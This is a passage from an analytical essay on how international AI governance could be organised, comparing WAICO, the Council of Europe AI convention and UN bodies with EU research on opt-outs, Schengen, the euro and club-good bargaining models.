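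Less formal bodies connect the groups better. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, all founding members of WAICO, also belong to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, alongside the United States, India and Japan. The OECD, an organisation of rich countries, hosts the partnership. In November 2024, Kenya joined the United States, Britain, France and Japan in a network of AI safety institutes, the Kenya News Agency reported. It was the only African member. Kenya could connect the networks much as A can connect B and C in the running example, though it has far less technical capacity than A.

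It is too early to tell how WAICO will affect this pattern. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, notes that most members have limited technological capabilities. It leaves open whether the organisation's loose structure will let them choose their own approach or lead them to adopt Chinese standards. If they adopt Chinese standards, states that thought they were joining an à la carte arrangement could end up in the outer tier of a system centred on China. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. That would give a country like B, which needs laboratories and trained staff more than another declaration, a practical reason to join.

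### A choice inside the convention

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but it gives each party a choice about other private activity. A party can apply the convention's principles and duties to private companies directly or take "other measures" that address the same risks. The second option was a compromise with governments, above all the United States, that had wanted to limit the treaty to the public sector.

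Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the duties directly to private companies. The EU made the same choice when it ratified, and declared that it would apply the duties through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. These are the only three declarations on private companies in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The other signatories can wait until they ratify to make theirs, and a party may change its declaration later.

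In principle, Ukraine is choosing only how to meet its obligations, as companies do under the EU's code of practice. It must still address the risks that private AI creates, and it cannot use the option to weaken its existing human rights duties. But the Commission can fine a company whose alternative falls short, whereas a state that chooses other measures will face only findings and recommendations from a conference of fellow governments. The two options might therefore differ greatly in practice.

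If C joined the convention under the direct option, it would have to extend the rule on notice to private chatbots, which is roughly commitment 3. Under the other option, it could issue voluntary guidance to developers and argue that this dealt with the risk. C and Norway would both count as full parties. A table of signatures, like the EUDIFF datasets, would therefore not show the most important difference between them.

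Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also does not cover research and development, unless tests of a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Every party gets these exceptions, so they limit what the regime covers without creating different classes of member. But in practice, each government will make the first judgement about what its security requires. C might classify a system that scans political posts as a security tool, while Norway might treat a similar system as ordinary policing.

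The exceptions also affect the safety commitments in the running example. Much of the work on whether a model could help someone build a mass-casualty weapon takes place before release, during research and development, or inside security agencies. The convention's principles of reliability and oversight are somewhat relevant to commitments 1 and 2, but it contains no specific duty to keep AI systems correctable or to make them refuse help with weapons. It is most relevant to commitment 3 and to discrimination by public bodies. A state that wanted all five commitments would need other agreements too.

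### Shared priorities or fragmentation

Crossing memberships would matter less if the groups were adopting similar rules anyway. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) argue in *Pragmatic pluralism*, a University of Cambridge study, that something like this is happening. They collected 327 policy documents and press releases on AI, published between 2015 and 2024, from four organisations with mainly non-Western members.

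| Organisation | Documents |
|---|---|
| African Union | 99 |
| Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | 85 |
| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) | 72 |
| Group of 20 (G20), a forum of large economies | 71 |

The researchers used a large language model to help with a first sort of passages by theme, then checked the quotations by hand, developed the themes themselves, and mapped how they were connected. They found that all four organisations prioritised the same ten themes: digital transformation, the digital economy, transformative AI, gender equality, policy development, education and skills, international cooperation, work, climate and the environment, and AI strategy.

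Organisations use different tools for the same purpose, a pattern Turobov and colleagues call "functional equivalence". To reduce bias in algorithms, for example, APEC favours regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out systems under supervision, and ASEAN relies on fairness safeguards when a system goes into use. The African Union wants data that represents African cultures, and the G20 wants data from a variety of languages and cultures. Turobov and colleagues conclude that countries can make their systems of governance work together without adopting identical rules.

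Turobov's later article, *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026), extends the claim to 1,041 documents, adding the United Nations, the OECD, the World Trade Organization and NATO. Turobov argues that the convergence comes from shared problems and should therefore outlast agreements that depend on good relations between governments.

The evidence is fairly good for shared priorities but weak for equivalent results. The researchers studied what organisations wrote, so they could not observe whether a sandbox in one country reduces bias as much as better data in another. Many of the themes are so broad that two governments could share them and agree on nothing else. Any document about AI policy, for example, will probably mention "policy development". None of the ten themes covers what an AI system should refuse to do or how it should discuss religion.

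According to Turobov, four different approaches to transparency all let people examine, contest and correct decisions. In APEC, human officials keep the final authority over decisions. ASEAN wants people to know when an AI system affects a decision about them. The African Union asks for explanations that make sense in the local culture, and the G20 relies on common principles. But a notice that an algorithm rejected someone's loan application does not by itself give that person anywhere to appeal. Turobov also writes that ASEAN "mandates" disclosure, while the original study describes ASEAN's methods as voluntary standards and user notifications.

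The organisations also overlap in membership. Seven members of ASEAN belong to APEC, Indonesia and South Africa are in the G20, and the African Union joined the G20 in 2023. Turobov notes that the G20 endorsed the OECD's AI principles, which suggests that some of the similarity came from copying. The convergence is still real, but it may be less durable than Turobov hopes if it depends on officials borrowing from the same few texts.

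The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that the ideal of consistent rules across borders ended in 2025, because the EU, China, American states and dozens of other countries were writing incompatible ones. It predicts that the rules that matter will increasingly emerge where people use AI, such as in banks' credit decisions, pharmaceutical laboratories and city governments. It therefore advises companies to learn to work with fragmentation instead of waiting for a summit to end it.

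The two views are closer than their language suggests, because Turobov and colleagues do not want uniform rules either. The disagreement is about whether different rules can be compatible. The best evidence that they can would be a regulator accepting a safety test or audit from a country with different rules. "Functional equivalence" would be a fair description if this became routine, but if every country demanded its own test, developers would face fragmentation however similar the countries' priorities were.

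Accepting fragmentation is also more harmful for some commitments than for others. A bank can follow one set of rules on credit in Brazil and another in Japan, and few people outside either country will notice. Commitment 2 can't be divided by country in this way, and priorities overlap least on that subject.

### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for non-military AI in August 2025, both open to more countries than either treaty. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where all member states can discuss policy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report on the evidence without telling governments what to do. The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* credits Kenya with helping to establish both bodies.

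The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, shortly before WAICO launched. TNW reports that the United States argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality. The General Assembly had appointed the panel's members in February by 117 votes to 2, and the United States voted against.

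Neither body fits any of the three models, because neither gives states commitments that they could be exempted from. The Dialogue resembles an à la carte arrangement only in that states can choose which subjects to discuss. The panel is closer to the kind of shared institution that Demertzis and colleagues wanted at the base of a European club of clubs. If B and C both trusted its findings on the information models contain about pathogens, they would at least start from the same facts when negotiating commitment 2. But the panel cannot inspect a laboratory without its consent.

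Britain wants to go further, and on 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham has suggested that international principles should come before a dedicated British law.

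The Compact is still only a proposal, so its model isn't settled. As Britain describes it, it most resembles a common core, with a few principles for everybody and human control first among them. That principle is close to commitment 1, which A, B and C all accept. The G20 includes seven of the eight states in the table, and Kenya is represented indirectly through the African Union. Other countries, though, could see the same process as a core group writing the rules first and inviting them to join later.

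The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the Compact or insist on a weaker version. Governments can easily endorse human control as long as nobody defines it, but independent checks would require them to decide who may examine a developer's models. Whether the Compact was multi-speed or à la carte would depend on its details. It would be multi-speed if it gave countries without inspectors until 2030 to set up a system of checks and helped them pay for it. It would be à la carte if governments could endorse human control and leave out independent checks, as C probably would.

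## Cohesion: whether outsiders are drawn in or drift away

If C endorsed human control of AI but not independent checks, the other states would want to know whether C was likely to accept them later. Europe has examples of both outcomes. Five countries signed the Schengen agreement in 1985, and by 1996 thirteen of the EU's fifteen members had joined it. Denmark has never adopted the euro, and Britain, which had several major opt-outs, later left the EU.

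### Benefits that attract outsiders

Kölliker (2001), in *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union?*, argues that whether outsiders are drawn in or drift away depends heavily on the kind of benefit the cooperating states produce. It matters whether the benefit is excludable, meaning that the states can withhold it from outsiders, and whether an additional user leaves less for the others, makes no difference to them or makes the benefit larger. These two properties give six types of good. Four of the examples below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*.

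| | Another user leaves less for the rest | Another user makes no difference | Another user adds to the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can withhold it | Food | A film in a cinema | A telephone network |
| Nobody can withhold it | Fish stocks | National defence | An open technical standard |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Some willing states go ahead and produce a benefit, while others stay out.
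2. If the group cannot withhold the benefit, outsiders enjoy it without bearing the costs and have little reason to join.
3. If the group can withhold it, each outsider has to weigh the cost of the rules against the loss of the benefit.
4. If every new member adds to the benefit, each entry makes membership more attractive to the states still outside. The existing members gain too, so they have a reason to let newcomers in.

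Outsiders therefore have most reason to join when the good resembles a telephone network, and least when it resembles a fish stock. If several countries agree to catch fewer fish, a country outside the agreement can catch more. Similarly, when governments agree on a minimum tax on company profits, staying out becomes more profitable, because a government outside the agreement can attract companies from all the members.

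The 2001 article compares four policies. Cooperation succeeded on the euro, Schengen and the Dublin Convention, which decides which state handles an asylum claim. Kölliker classes all three as network goods that members can withhold from outsiders. Tax harmonisation, the fish-stock case, had proved extraordinarily difficult. Kölliker's 2006 book extended the test to 15 cases in five policy areas, from about 1985 to 1999. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig report that the results supported the hypotheses that a stronger pull makes reluctant states more willing to join later and enthusiastic states more willing to start a group.

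Fifteen cases are few for a theory with six types of good, and some of the classifications are debatable. But the second hypothesis has a practical consequence for AI, which is that A may not go ahead at all if it expects that C will never follow.

### Why Schengen grew and the euro stalled

Schengen fits the theory well. Gehring's *Die Politik des koordinierten Alleingangs* describes how a small group of states broke a long deadlock over border checks by building a regime outside the EU's institutions. As Holzinger and Schimmelfennig summarise the argument, this changed the outsiders' position in three ways. They could no longer hold out for a different scheme, because they now had to choose between Schengen's rules and no passport-free travel. The group's stricter controls at its outer borders disadvantaged them. They also could not benefit from open borders without joining. Outsiders whose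 preferences were already fairly close to the rules therefore had a reason to join.

According to *Das Schengener Abkommen (I und II)*, on the German reference site Lernhelfer, Italy joined the Schengen agreement in 1990, Portugal and Spain in 1991, Greece in 1992, Austria in 1995, and Denmark, Finland and Sweden in 1996. Norway and Iceland, which are not in the EU, also joined, because staying out would have ended their decades-old passport union with the other Nordic countries. Keeping passport-free travel with a neighbour gave Ireland a reason to stay out. It had a similar arrangement with Britain, which did not want to join, and joining alone would have required passport checks at the border with Northern Ireland.

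The euro is harder to judge. It is an excludable network good, since a currency becomes more useful as more trading partners adopt it. In 2001 Kölliker could count it as a success. In 2012 Holzinger and Schimmelfennig listed it among the cases that contradict the theory, because it had not drawn in the countries with opt-outs. They attribute this to governments' fear of losing referendums. Danish voters rejected the euro in 2000, and Swedish voters rejected it in 2003.

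The two verdicts are about different countries, since the euro drew in states like B but not states like C. The ten states that have adopted it since 1999 were all legally required to do so and had governments that wanted to.

Britain's treatment of the Social Protocol, an agreement on workers' rights, departs from Kölliker's model in the opposite way. Britain opted out in the Maastricht Treaty, then joined after Labour won the 1997 election. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig attribute the change to the new government's ideology rather than to the policy's attraction for outsiders. Kölliker conceded that his model leaves out ideology and domestic constraints. For commitment 5, on religion, family and sexuality, an election in C might therefore matter more than any benefit A could offer.

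### Which AI benefits could be withheld

Kölliker's cases all come from the EU, so applying the theory to AI is an inference. Some benefits of a regime of AI values would attract outsiders much more strongly than others.

| Benefit | Can members withhold it? | Effect of another member | Expected pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition of approvals | Yes | Adds a market | Strong |
| Shared results from secret safety tests | Yes | Adds results, but also a possible leak | Strong for states that cannot run their own tests |
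| Protection from a global catastrophe | No | Depends on what its developers can build | Weak |
| Higher standards for developers that can move abroad | No | Leaves them one fewer place to go | Weakest |

Under mutual recognition, a developer whose model passes the tests in one member state may offer it in all the others without further tests. A state that joins a larger group therefore gains easier access to more foreign markets. Europe gives some reason to expect this to draw outsiders in. In a 2011 conference paper, also called *Ever Looser Union?*, Schimmelfennig, Leuffen and Rittberger found that non-members often adopt the EU's regulatory rules, such as health and safety standards, and observed that the single market attracts them. But approvals in rival groups could have the opposite effect. If most of C's customers were in countries that recognised a different test, C could end up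 in Ireland's position.

Protection from a catastrophe resembles national defence, since people in C benefit from A's safeguards whatever C has signed. A state without advanced developers can free-ride on those safeguards without doing much harm. Free-riding is riskier for C, which has good engineers, because a model trained there that helped someone build a weapon would endanger C's own citizens. C might therefore test its models privately and still refuse to sign, and the other states couldn't tell whether it had tested them.

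The last row shows the AI equivalent of tax competition. If commitments 1 and 2 made development slower or more expensive, some companies might move to C, and C would gain more from staying out as more states joined.

Çelebi and Papaioannou (2024), in *International Unions and Integration*, model unions in which each state wants more integration when others integrate more. They find that this assumption matches the EU's history, in which flexible arrangements and enlargement accompanied deeper integration. In earlier models, one state's effort let the others do less. Mutual recognition fits Çelebi and Papaioannou's assumption, but protection from a catastrophe is closer to the earlier models, at least for states that have no dangerous AI models of their own.

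The European Policy Centre's *The end of European public goods* recommends that Europe think more about "club goods", which only participants receive. This advice has a limit for AI. A could withhold market access from C with fairly little harm to itself, but if it withheld a warning about a dangerous model to make C sign, the resulting accident might also harm A.

The theory leads to different expectations for the three models:

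- In a multi-speed regime, benefits that members can withhold would give B a reason to arrive on time. For the other commitments, the treaty would have to rely on its deadlines.
- In a multi-tier regime, the outer circle would shrink only if the core was open and kept something valuable for itself. A closed core would create the same desire to enter without letting anyone act on it.
- In an à la carte regime, agreements on approvals would probably fill up, while those on catastrophic risk would attract too few of the states that matter.

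### When one opt-out leads to another

Kölliker treats the group's rules as given, but Christian Jensen and Jonathan Slapin, in a 2012 article, allow them to change once the reluctant states have opted out. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig explain that, in this model, an opt-out can change which state casts the deciding vote. The remaining members then adopt stricter rules, which makes it harder for the outsiders to join later.

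Suppose seven states decide by majority how strict a test of political even-handedness should be. On a scale from 0 to 10, their preferred levels are 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The state in the middle has the deciding vote, so the test ends up at 5. If the two most reluctant states opt out, the middle state of the remaining five is the one at 7, so the test moves to 7. It was one point stricter than the state at 4 wanted and is now three points stricter. If that state and the state at 5 also leave, the test moves to 8. The state that wanted a 2 was three points away from the test when it opted out and is now six points away.

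A benefit that members can withhold may stop the process. Suppose each state would accept a test up to 2.5 points too strict to keep that benefit. The first two states still leave, and the state at 4 follows them, but the state at 5 stays. Changing the test now takes three votes from the four remaining members. Only two want it stricter, so the test stays at 7.

Both sides may welcome the first opt-out, though the state at 4 should worry. *The Politics of Multispeed Integration in the European Union* (Slapin and Jensen, 2015) notes that states wanting deeper integration propose a multi-speed approach to get around the laggards, and that laggards sometimes propose it to avoid policies they dislike.

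In European justice policy, one opt-out seems to have encouraged others. Denmark obtained an opt-out after its voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992. When the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997 moved asylum and border policy towards majority voting, Britain and Ireland obtained opt-outs too. But their shared travel area gave them a separate reason to opt out, so they might have done so without the Danish precedent.

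Schimmelfennig and Winzen looked for cascades in the euro crisis and the migration crisis, which hit the two most divided areas of EU policy. For each, they compared actual differentiation with the level they would have expected without the crisis. Differentiation was higher than expected in the euro crisis because governments responded by creating new institutions that most of the euro outsiders stayed out of. In the migration crisis, differentiation in asylum and border policy remained stable.

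That stability is not necessarily good news, because the governments had failed to agree on a thorough reform of the asylum system. They could also act alone without opting out. The European Policy Centre's *Schengen under Pressure* (2020) points out that Schengen's rules let a member bring back border checks in an emergency, and treats this flexibility as one of the area's strengths. An AI regime could include similar flexibility, such as a right to suspend recognition of a foreign approval for a few months after an accident. Without it, an accident might lead A and its partners to write a much stricter treaty, which B and C would find harder to meet.

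### Opinion after an opt-out

Governments usually hope that an opt-out will calm voters who dislike integration. *How differentiated integration shapes the constraining dissensus*, by Thomas Malang and Dominik Schraff, tests whether it does. Voters may behave like a thermostat and want more integration once they have received less. Alternatively, an opt-out could get voters and parties used to staying out, so that they ask for more opt-outs.

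The study covers EU members from 1994 to 2018, with 565 observations, each of one country in one year. The EU's Eurobarometer surveys asked people how fast they would like Europe to be built, from 1 (standing still) to 7 (as fast as possible). Malang and Schraff measured the parties' positions from their election manifestos. They took opt-outs from the EUDIFF1 dataset, excluding those that began when a country joined the EU. They then matched each country that had obtained a new opt-out with others that had not. The matched countries had the same record of opt-outs over the previous three years and similar earlier opinions, economies and levels of trust in the EU.

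After an opt-out, the speed of integration people wanted fell by 0.13 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Parties' average support for the EU fell by two-fifths of a standard deviation. Both effects were statistically significant for two years. After that, the estimates stayed negative but became too uncertain to interpret. People's view of the current speed of integration did not change, and there was no sign of a thermostatic response, in which an opt-out would increase demand for integration.

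The direction of the result seems fairly secure, but its size is less certain. The Eurobarometer did not ask the question every year, so Malang and Schraff had to estimate about 30 per cent of the values for older members and 45 per cent for newer ones. The fall was almost identical when they used only the fifteen older members. It was larger but briefer when they used a more demanding method to fill the gaps. They also treated all opt-outs alike, although a country's refusal of the euro is far more visible than a technical exception. A government may also ask for an opt-out because it senses that opinion is about to turn, and matching on past opinion cannot fully rule this out.

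Other research they describe is more favourable to opt-outs. Schraff and Schimmelfennig found that Danes, especially Eurosceptic ones, considered the EU more democratic after Denmark's referendum on its justice opt-out. Vergioglou and Hegewald found that the EU's image improved when a country received an opt-out its public wanted, and when Latvia and Lithuania ended an unwanted exclusion by joining the euro. Support fell considerably when others kept a country out, as with Romania and Bulgaria in Schengen, or refused it an opt-out it had asked for.

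These findings are compatible. People may think better of a club that lets them skip some activities and still not want to take them up. An exemption from commitment 5 could therefore make C's citizens more content with the regime but less likely to accept that commitment. Excluding B from the shared tests would be more damaging, because B's public would resent having others decide for it.

### Rejoining without giving up the opt-out

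Governments with opt-outs from EU policies often take part in them anyway. Jachtenfuchs, Genschel and Migliorati (2022), in *Report on patterns of variation in DI*, examined 81 EU funds, agencies and similar schemes set up since the early 1990s in justice, defence and monetary policy. Each scheme was open to every state with an opt-out in that field, which gave these states 181 opportunities to take part in total. They used 73 per cent of them.

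| Country | Opportunities | Share used |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 89 | 65% |
| United Kingdom | 47 | 76% |
| Ireland | 38 | 89% |
| Sweden | 7 | 57% |

Sometimes the EU based a scheme on a part of the treaties that the opt-out did not cover. Denmark could join the European Defence Fund because the fund came under market rules. In other cases the outsider signed a separate agreement. Jachtenfuchs and colleagues explain the pattern by how much each side loses when a country stays out.

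| | Absence costs the insiders a lot | Absence costs the insiders little |
|---|---|---|
| Absence costs the outsider a lot | Both sides arrange a return: the Irish rescue of 2010 | The outsider returns on the insiders' terms: Britain and Frontex |
| Absence costs the outsider little | The insiders invite and the outsider declines: the euro | Neither side minds: Denmark's defence opt-out |

When Ireland's banks failed in 2010, Britain offered it up to €3.8 billion in loans, Sweden €600 million and Denmark €400 million, although none of the three used the euro. British savers had money in an Irish bank, and Denmark's largest bank owned an Irish subsidiary. Britain and Ireland had a less equal arrangement with Frontex, the EU's border agency. The members refused to let them join fully. From 2006 they contributed money and could take part in some operations, but they had no vote.

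The 73 per cent figure overstates how often states chose to return. Some of the justice schemes required unanimity, and the opt-outs did not apply to them, so Denmark, Britain and Ireland took part by default. Britain also disliked a 2010 emergency fund guaranteed by the EU's budget, but the others could approve it by majority and Britain could not stay out.

Even so, the study shows that a legal opt-out can greatly exaggerate a state's distance from the others. *Differentiated integration as symbolic politics?* (Genschel, Jachtenfuchs and Migliorati, 2023) argues that the return of the outsiders may be the most important consequence of such opt-outs. C could make a similar bargain on commitment 2, telling its voters that no foreign body inspects its laboratories while its engineers exchanged test results with A's under a technical agreement. That would make people safer, but C would have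 no obligation to continue the exchange.

### Did opt-outs lead to Brexit?

Britain had new opt-outs in nine of the years Malang and Schraff studied, more than any other country. In 2016 its voters chose by 52 to 48 per cent to leave the EU. Malang and Schraff call Brexit "an extreme but telling case" of opt-outs that created demand for more. Even the extra exemptions the government had negotiated a few months earlier did not satisfy the voters.

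The case for a causal link is weaker than this sequence suggests. Denmark had new opt-outs in eight years and Sweden in seven, but neither has come close to leaving, and Denmark has given up its defence opt-out. Britain's Euroscepticism also predated its opt-outs and was the main reason it asked for them. If Britain had been unable to opt out of the euro, it might have vetoed the Maastricht Treaty or left sooner.

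The Leave campaign focused on immigration from the EU and on who makes British laws. Britain had no opt-out from the free movement of workers, and in 2004 it declined to use the temporary restrictions on workers from the new member states. Britain had therefore accepted more integration than many other members on immigration, perhaps the issue that mattered most in 2016.

The opt-outs may still have made leaving easier. Britain had kept its own currency and passport checks, so it had less to rebuild than a member of the euro and Schengen would. The opt-outs may also have encouraged politicians to present membership as a series of concessions to avoid. But these effects would only have added to an existing dislike of the EU. No other member has left since, and one case is not enough to conclude that opt-outs generally lead to exit.

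### From the EU to a looser regime

The evidence is most encouraging for multi-speed, although it cannot show whether outsiders join for the benefits or because the law requires it, since the later entrants to the euro had both reasons. The experience of Bulgaria and Romania suggests that a long exclusion damages the regime's standing in the country that has to wait, which is a reason to keep B's delay short.

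In a multi-tier regime, the tiers would probably last. After an opt-out, voters and parties move slightly further from the core, and new treaties widen the legal gap. Outer states can still cooperate with the core in practice, though mostly where they have something to lose. The à la carte model has been tested much less. The rejoining study covers only four countries, and Denmark accounts for almost half of the opportunities to rejoin. The evidence doesn't show how a regime would hold together if most of its members picked different commitments.

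A loose AI regime would also lack much of what kept the European outsiders close. Denmark could join the defence fund because it belonged to the same market and contributed to the same budget. C might have no such connection to A, so each quiet return would need a new agreement. Cascades would also look different if changes to an AI treaty bound only the states that ratified them, because a reluctant member could keep the old text instead of leaving. Members would then drift apart as they became bound by different versions of the same commitment, and few would announce an opt-out.

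The effect on public opinion might be smaller. People notice which currency they use and whether they have to show a passport, but few would know whether their government had joined a scheme for testing AI models. Commitment 5 would be the most likely exception, since a party could easily campaign on what chatbots tell children about marriage.

A state would also have less to lose by leaving an AI regime than by leaving the EU. Other governments could see Britain spend years negotiating its exit and lose its place in the single market. A state that left an AI regime might lose only access to some test results and a faster route to foreign customers. If its developers were good enough to do without both, the fact that no country has followed Britain out of the EU would be weak evidence that the state would stay.

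## Bargaining power inside the regime and against outsiders

A state that would lose little by leaving a regime can also bargain hard while it stays. If every decision required unanimity, C could veto any test it found too strict, and A would have to accept C's level or do without a common rule. A would usually respond by threatening to go ahead in a smaller group. *Club-in-the-club* (Berglöf, Burkart and colleagues, 2012) works out mathematically when such a threat succeeds.

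### How the threat of an inner group works

In their model, N members produce a common good together, and the lowest effort in the group determines how much everyone gets. A shared border works roughly like this, because smugglers will use its weakest section. Each member's payoff is

N·e − θe²/2

where e is the lowest effort in the group and θ is the member's cost. The first term is the benefit, which is the same for all members and grows with their number. The second term is the cost of the effort, which rises faster and faster as e increases. A member does best at e = N/θ, so members with high costs want less effort.

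Suppose ten members have costs spaced evenly from 1 to 5. The lowest-cost member wants an effort of 10 and the highest-cost member wants 2. Under unanimity, the highest-cost member holds the group to 2, where its payoff is 10×2 − 5×2²/2 = 10. The lowest-cost member's payoff is 18, although it would have been 50 at its preferred effort of 10.

Now suppose that the other nine can form an inner group with a higher standard, and that this split would reduce the highest-cost member's payoff by 5 (an illustrative figure). If it stayed out, its payoff would be 10 − 5 = 5. It therefore prefers to join if 10e − 5e²/2 is at least 5, which holds up to an effort of about 3.4. At that level the inner group includes all ten members, and the whole group makes about 70 per cent more effort than before. Seven members are better off than they were at an effort of 2, and the three with the highest costs are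 worse off.

Berglöf and colleagues identify two conditions for this result. The inner group must be able to form without the consent of the excluded members, who would otherwise veto it, and its formation must hurt them. The threat also depends on expectations, because an inner group needs at least two members. If each of the nine thinks nobody else will move, the whole group can stay at 2 indefinitely.

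The inner group sometimes forms anyway, but in the model this can happen only if the highest cost is more than N times the lowest and the split does little damage. The ten members above cannot split, because their costs differ by only a factor of five. A smaller group produces a smaller benefit, so the fifth member, with a cost of about 2.8, would want an effort of only 1.8 in an inner group of five, less than the 2 it already makes. If the highest cost were 20 instead of 5, unanimity would limit everyone's effort to 0.5, and the fifth member would want slightly more than that in a group of five. A split would then be possible, but it would do almost no damage.

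Majority voting removes the need for the threat. Under a simple majority, the fifth member has the deciding vote and effort rises to 3.6. No inner group forms, because the states that would lead it no longer gain enough by separating. The highest-cost member gets 3.6, less than the 5 it kept under the threat, so a state like C might prefer to keep its veto and be threatened occasionally. Somewhat larger majorities can also prevent a split, but the more the members differ, the lower the required majority has to be.

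Berglöf and colleagues cite the euro as a case where the threat worked, since Belgium, Greece and Italy made painful budget cuts to avoid being left out. They also think the EU's gradual move to majority voting fits their model, because it happened as enlargement made the members more diverse. Both cases are consistent with the model, and so is the capital markets deal of 2026, which followed the group of six's threat to go ahead. But none of them tests it, because governments had other reasons to cut deficits and change the voting rules.

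### When outsiders gain from the group's work

An inner group cannot put pressure on outsiders by threatening to go ahead without them if they benefit from what it does. Harstad (2006) analyses this case in *Flexible Integration*. In his model, each state privately gains or loses from taking part, and its participation also benefits other states, including those that stay out.

Suppose the most willing state would privately gain 3 from joining, the least willing would lose 7, and the rest are spread evenly between them. If all the other states joined, a state would gain a further 4 as a member or 3 as an outsider. These benefits shrink in proportion if fewer join. When each state chooses for itself, it ignores how its participation benefits the rest, so only a third join, although the total gain would be highest if three-quarters did. If outsiders received none of the benefit from members'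 participation, half of the states would join.

Free choice can therefore be worse than a single decision for everyone. In this example, the average state gains 2 if all must take part and about 1.6 if each one chooses. Harstad finds that free choice is better when states differ a lot and the effects on others are small. His condition implies that, for free choice to be better, the gap between the most and least keen states has to be roughly three and a half to four times the benefit each participant gets from full participation. In the example, the gap is only two and a half times that benefit.

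Nobody can force C to sign a treaty on AI, so a single decision for everyone isn't possible. Harstad's other remedy is a minimum participation rule, under which the agreement has no effect until enough states have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's emissions. After the United States withdrew, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, so Russia could not stay out and still benefit from the others' cuts. Harstad cites a list of 297 environmental treaties, only nine of which specify no minimum.

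For the AI commitments, whether C gains or loses when others go ahead without it matters more than how much. If A and B agreed to recognise each other's approvals of new models, C's developers would fall behind, so A's threat to go ahead would put pressure on C. But if A threatened to test its own models for weapons knowledge without C, C could free-ride. A treaty on commitment 2 could instead take effect only after the states with the most capable developers had ratified it. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications, so it doesn't depend on any of those states ratifying.

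Such a rule gives C the power to delay the treaty for everyone, and C may ask for something in return for not using it.

### Do outsiders lose influence?

Governments that consider an opt-out often hear that they will lose influence in every policy area. Before Sweden's 2003 referendum on the euro, the deputy finance minister, Gunnar Lund, guaranteed that a "no" would weaken Sweden in economic, agricultural, environmental and all other policy. The reasoning is that the other members see an opt-out as free-riding and stop treating the outsider as a partner.

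Naurin and Lindahl (2009), in *Out in the Cold?*, tested this claim on Britain, Sweden and Denmark. Their team conducted 618 telephone interviews with national representatives in the Council of the EU, where governments negotiate laws. They did 130 interviews in 2003, 231 in 2006 and 257 in 2009, and more than 80 per cent of those approached took part each time. The interviewers asked the representatives which member states they cooperated with most often to develop a common position. The first country named got ten points, the second nine, and so on. A country's average score from all the others is its "network capital", which measures how many potential partners it has for exchanging information and building coalitions.

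Britain ranked at the top with Germany and France in all three years, well ahead of Italy, which had the same number of votes. Sweden came fourth each time, with Denmark close behind. Austria, Finland and Ireland, which are similar in size and use the euro, ranked lower. The result hardly changed when Naurin and Lindahl counted only the answers of euro members. In 2003 those respondents gave Sweden more than twice as many points as Austria. On the committee for economic policy, where resentment should have been strongest, they named Britain and Denmark even more often than in other fields.

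In 2003 the team also asked directly whether staying out of the euro affected cooperation, and 102 of 129 respondents said it made no difference. On the economic policy committee, however, only three of the ten respondents saw no effect, and five said it mattered only on issues related to the euro. That sample is tiny, but the result makes sense. An outsider seems to lose influence over the policy it stays out of, but not much elsewhere.

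These interviews took place before the euro crisis, which moved important decisions into meetings of the euro members. *Cooperation in the Council of the EU* (Johansson, Larsson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with surveys from 2015, 2018 and 2021. It compared 2,214 links between pairs of countries and found no effect of euro membership, even in the 2021 data alone. Sweden and Denmark still ranked fourth and fifth. The 2021 survey gives little support to the remaining outsiders' fears of losing influence without Britain, which *Non-euro Countries in the EU after Brexit* (Tokarski and Funk, 2019) had reported.

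The decision to leave did damage Britain, whose network capital fell by 53 per cent between 2015 and 2018. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, found a similar change in its own surveys. According to its *Loss adjustment*, the share of German respondents' votes that went to Britain as a country with shared interests fell from 9 to 4 per cent between 2016 and 2018. Partners apparently tolerated a member that stayed out of some policies permanently, but not one that was leaving altogether.

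ECFR's *How the frugal four could grow in number and influence* reports another survey, in which Denmark ranked only fifteenth among the countries that others contacted most, just behind Estonia. This survey covered more than 800 officials and experts in the national capitals during the coronavirus pandemic, whereas the Council surveys asked the negotiators themselves. Denmark may be a popular partner in Brussels working groups but attract much less attention elsewhere.

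### What outsiders do to stay involved

Opting out may have drawbacks even for states that keep a high rank, because they may have had to work hard to keep it. *Opting out of an ever closer union* (Adler-Nissen, 2011) draws on 123 interviews with officials from Britain, Denmark, eleven other states and the EU institutions. Ministers had presented the opt-outs to voters as a defence of sovereignty, but in Brussels, British and Danish officials played them down as practical or temporary matters and tried to take part in as much as they could. A British official said it was best to opt in to a new justice law from the beginning, because Britain then had full influence on it.

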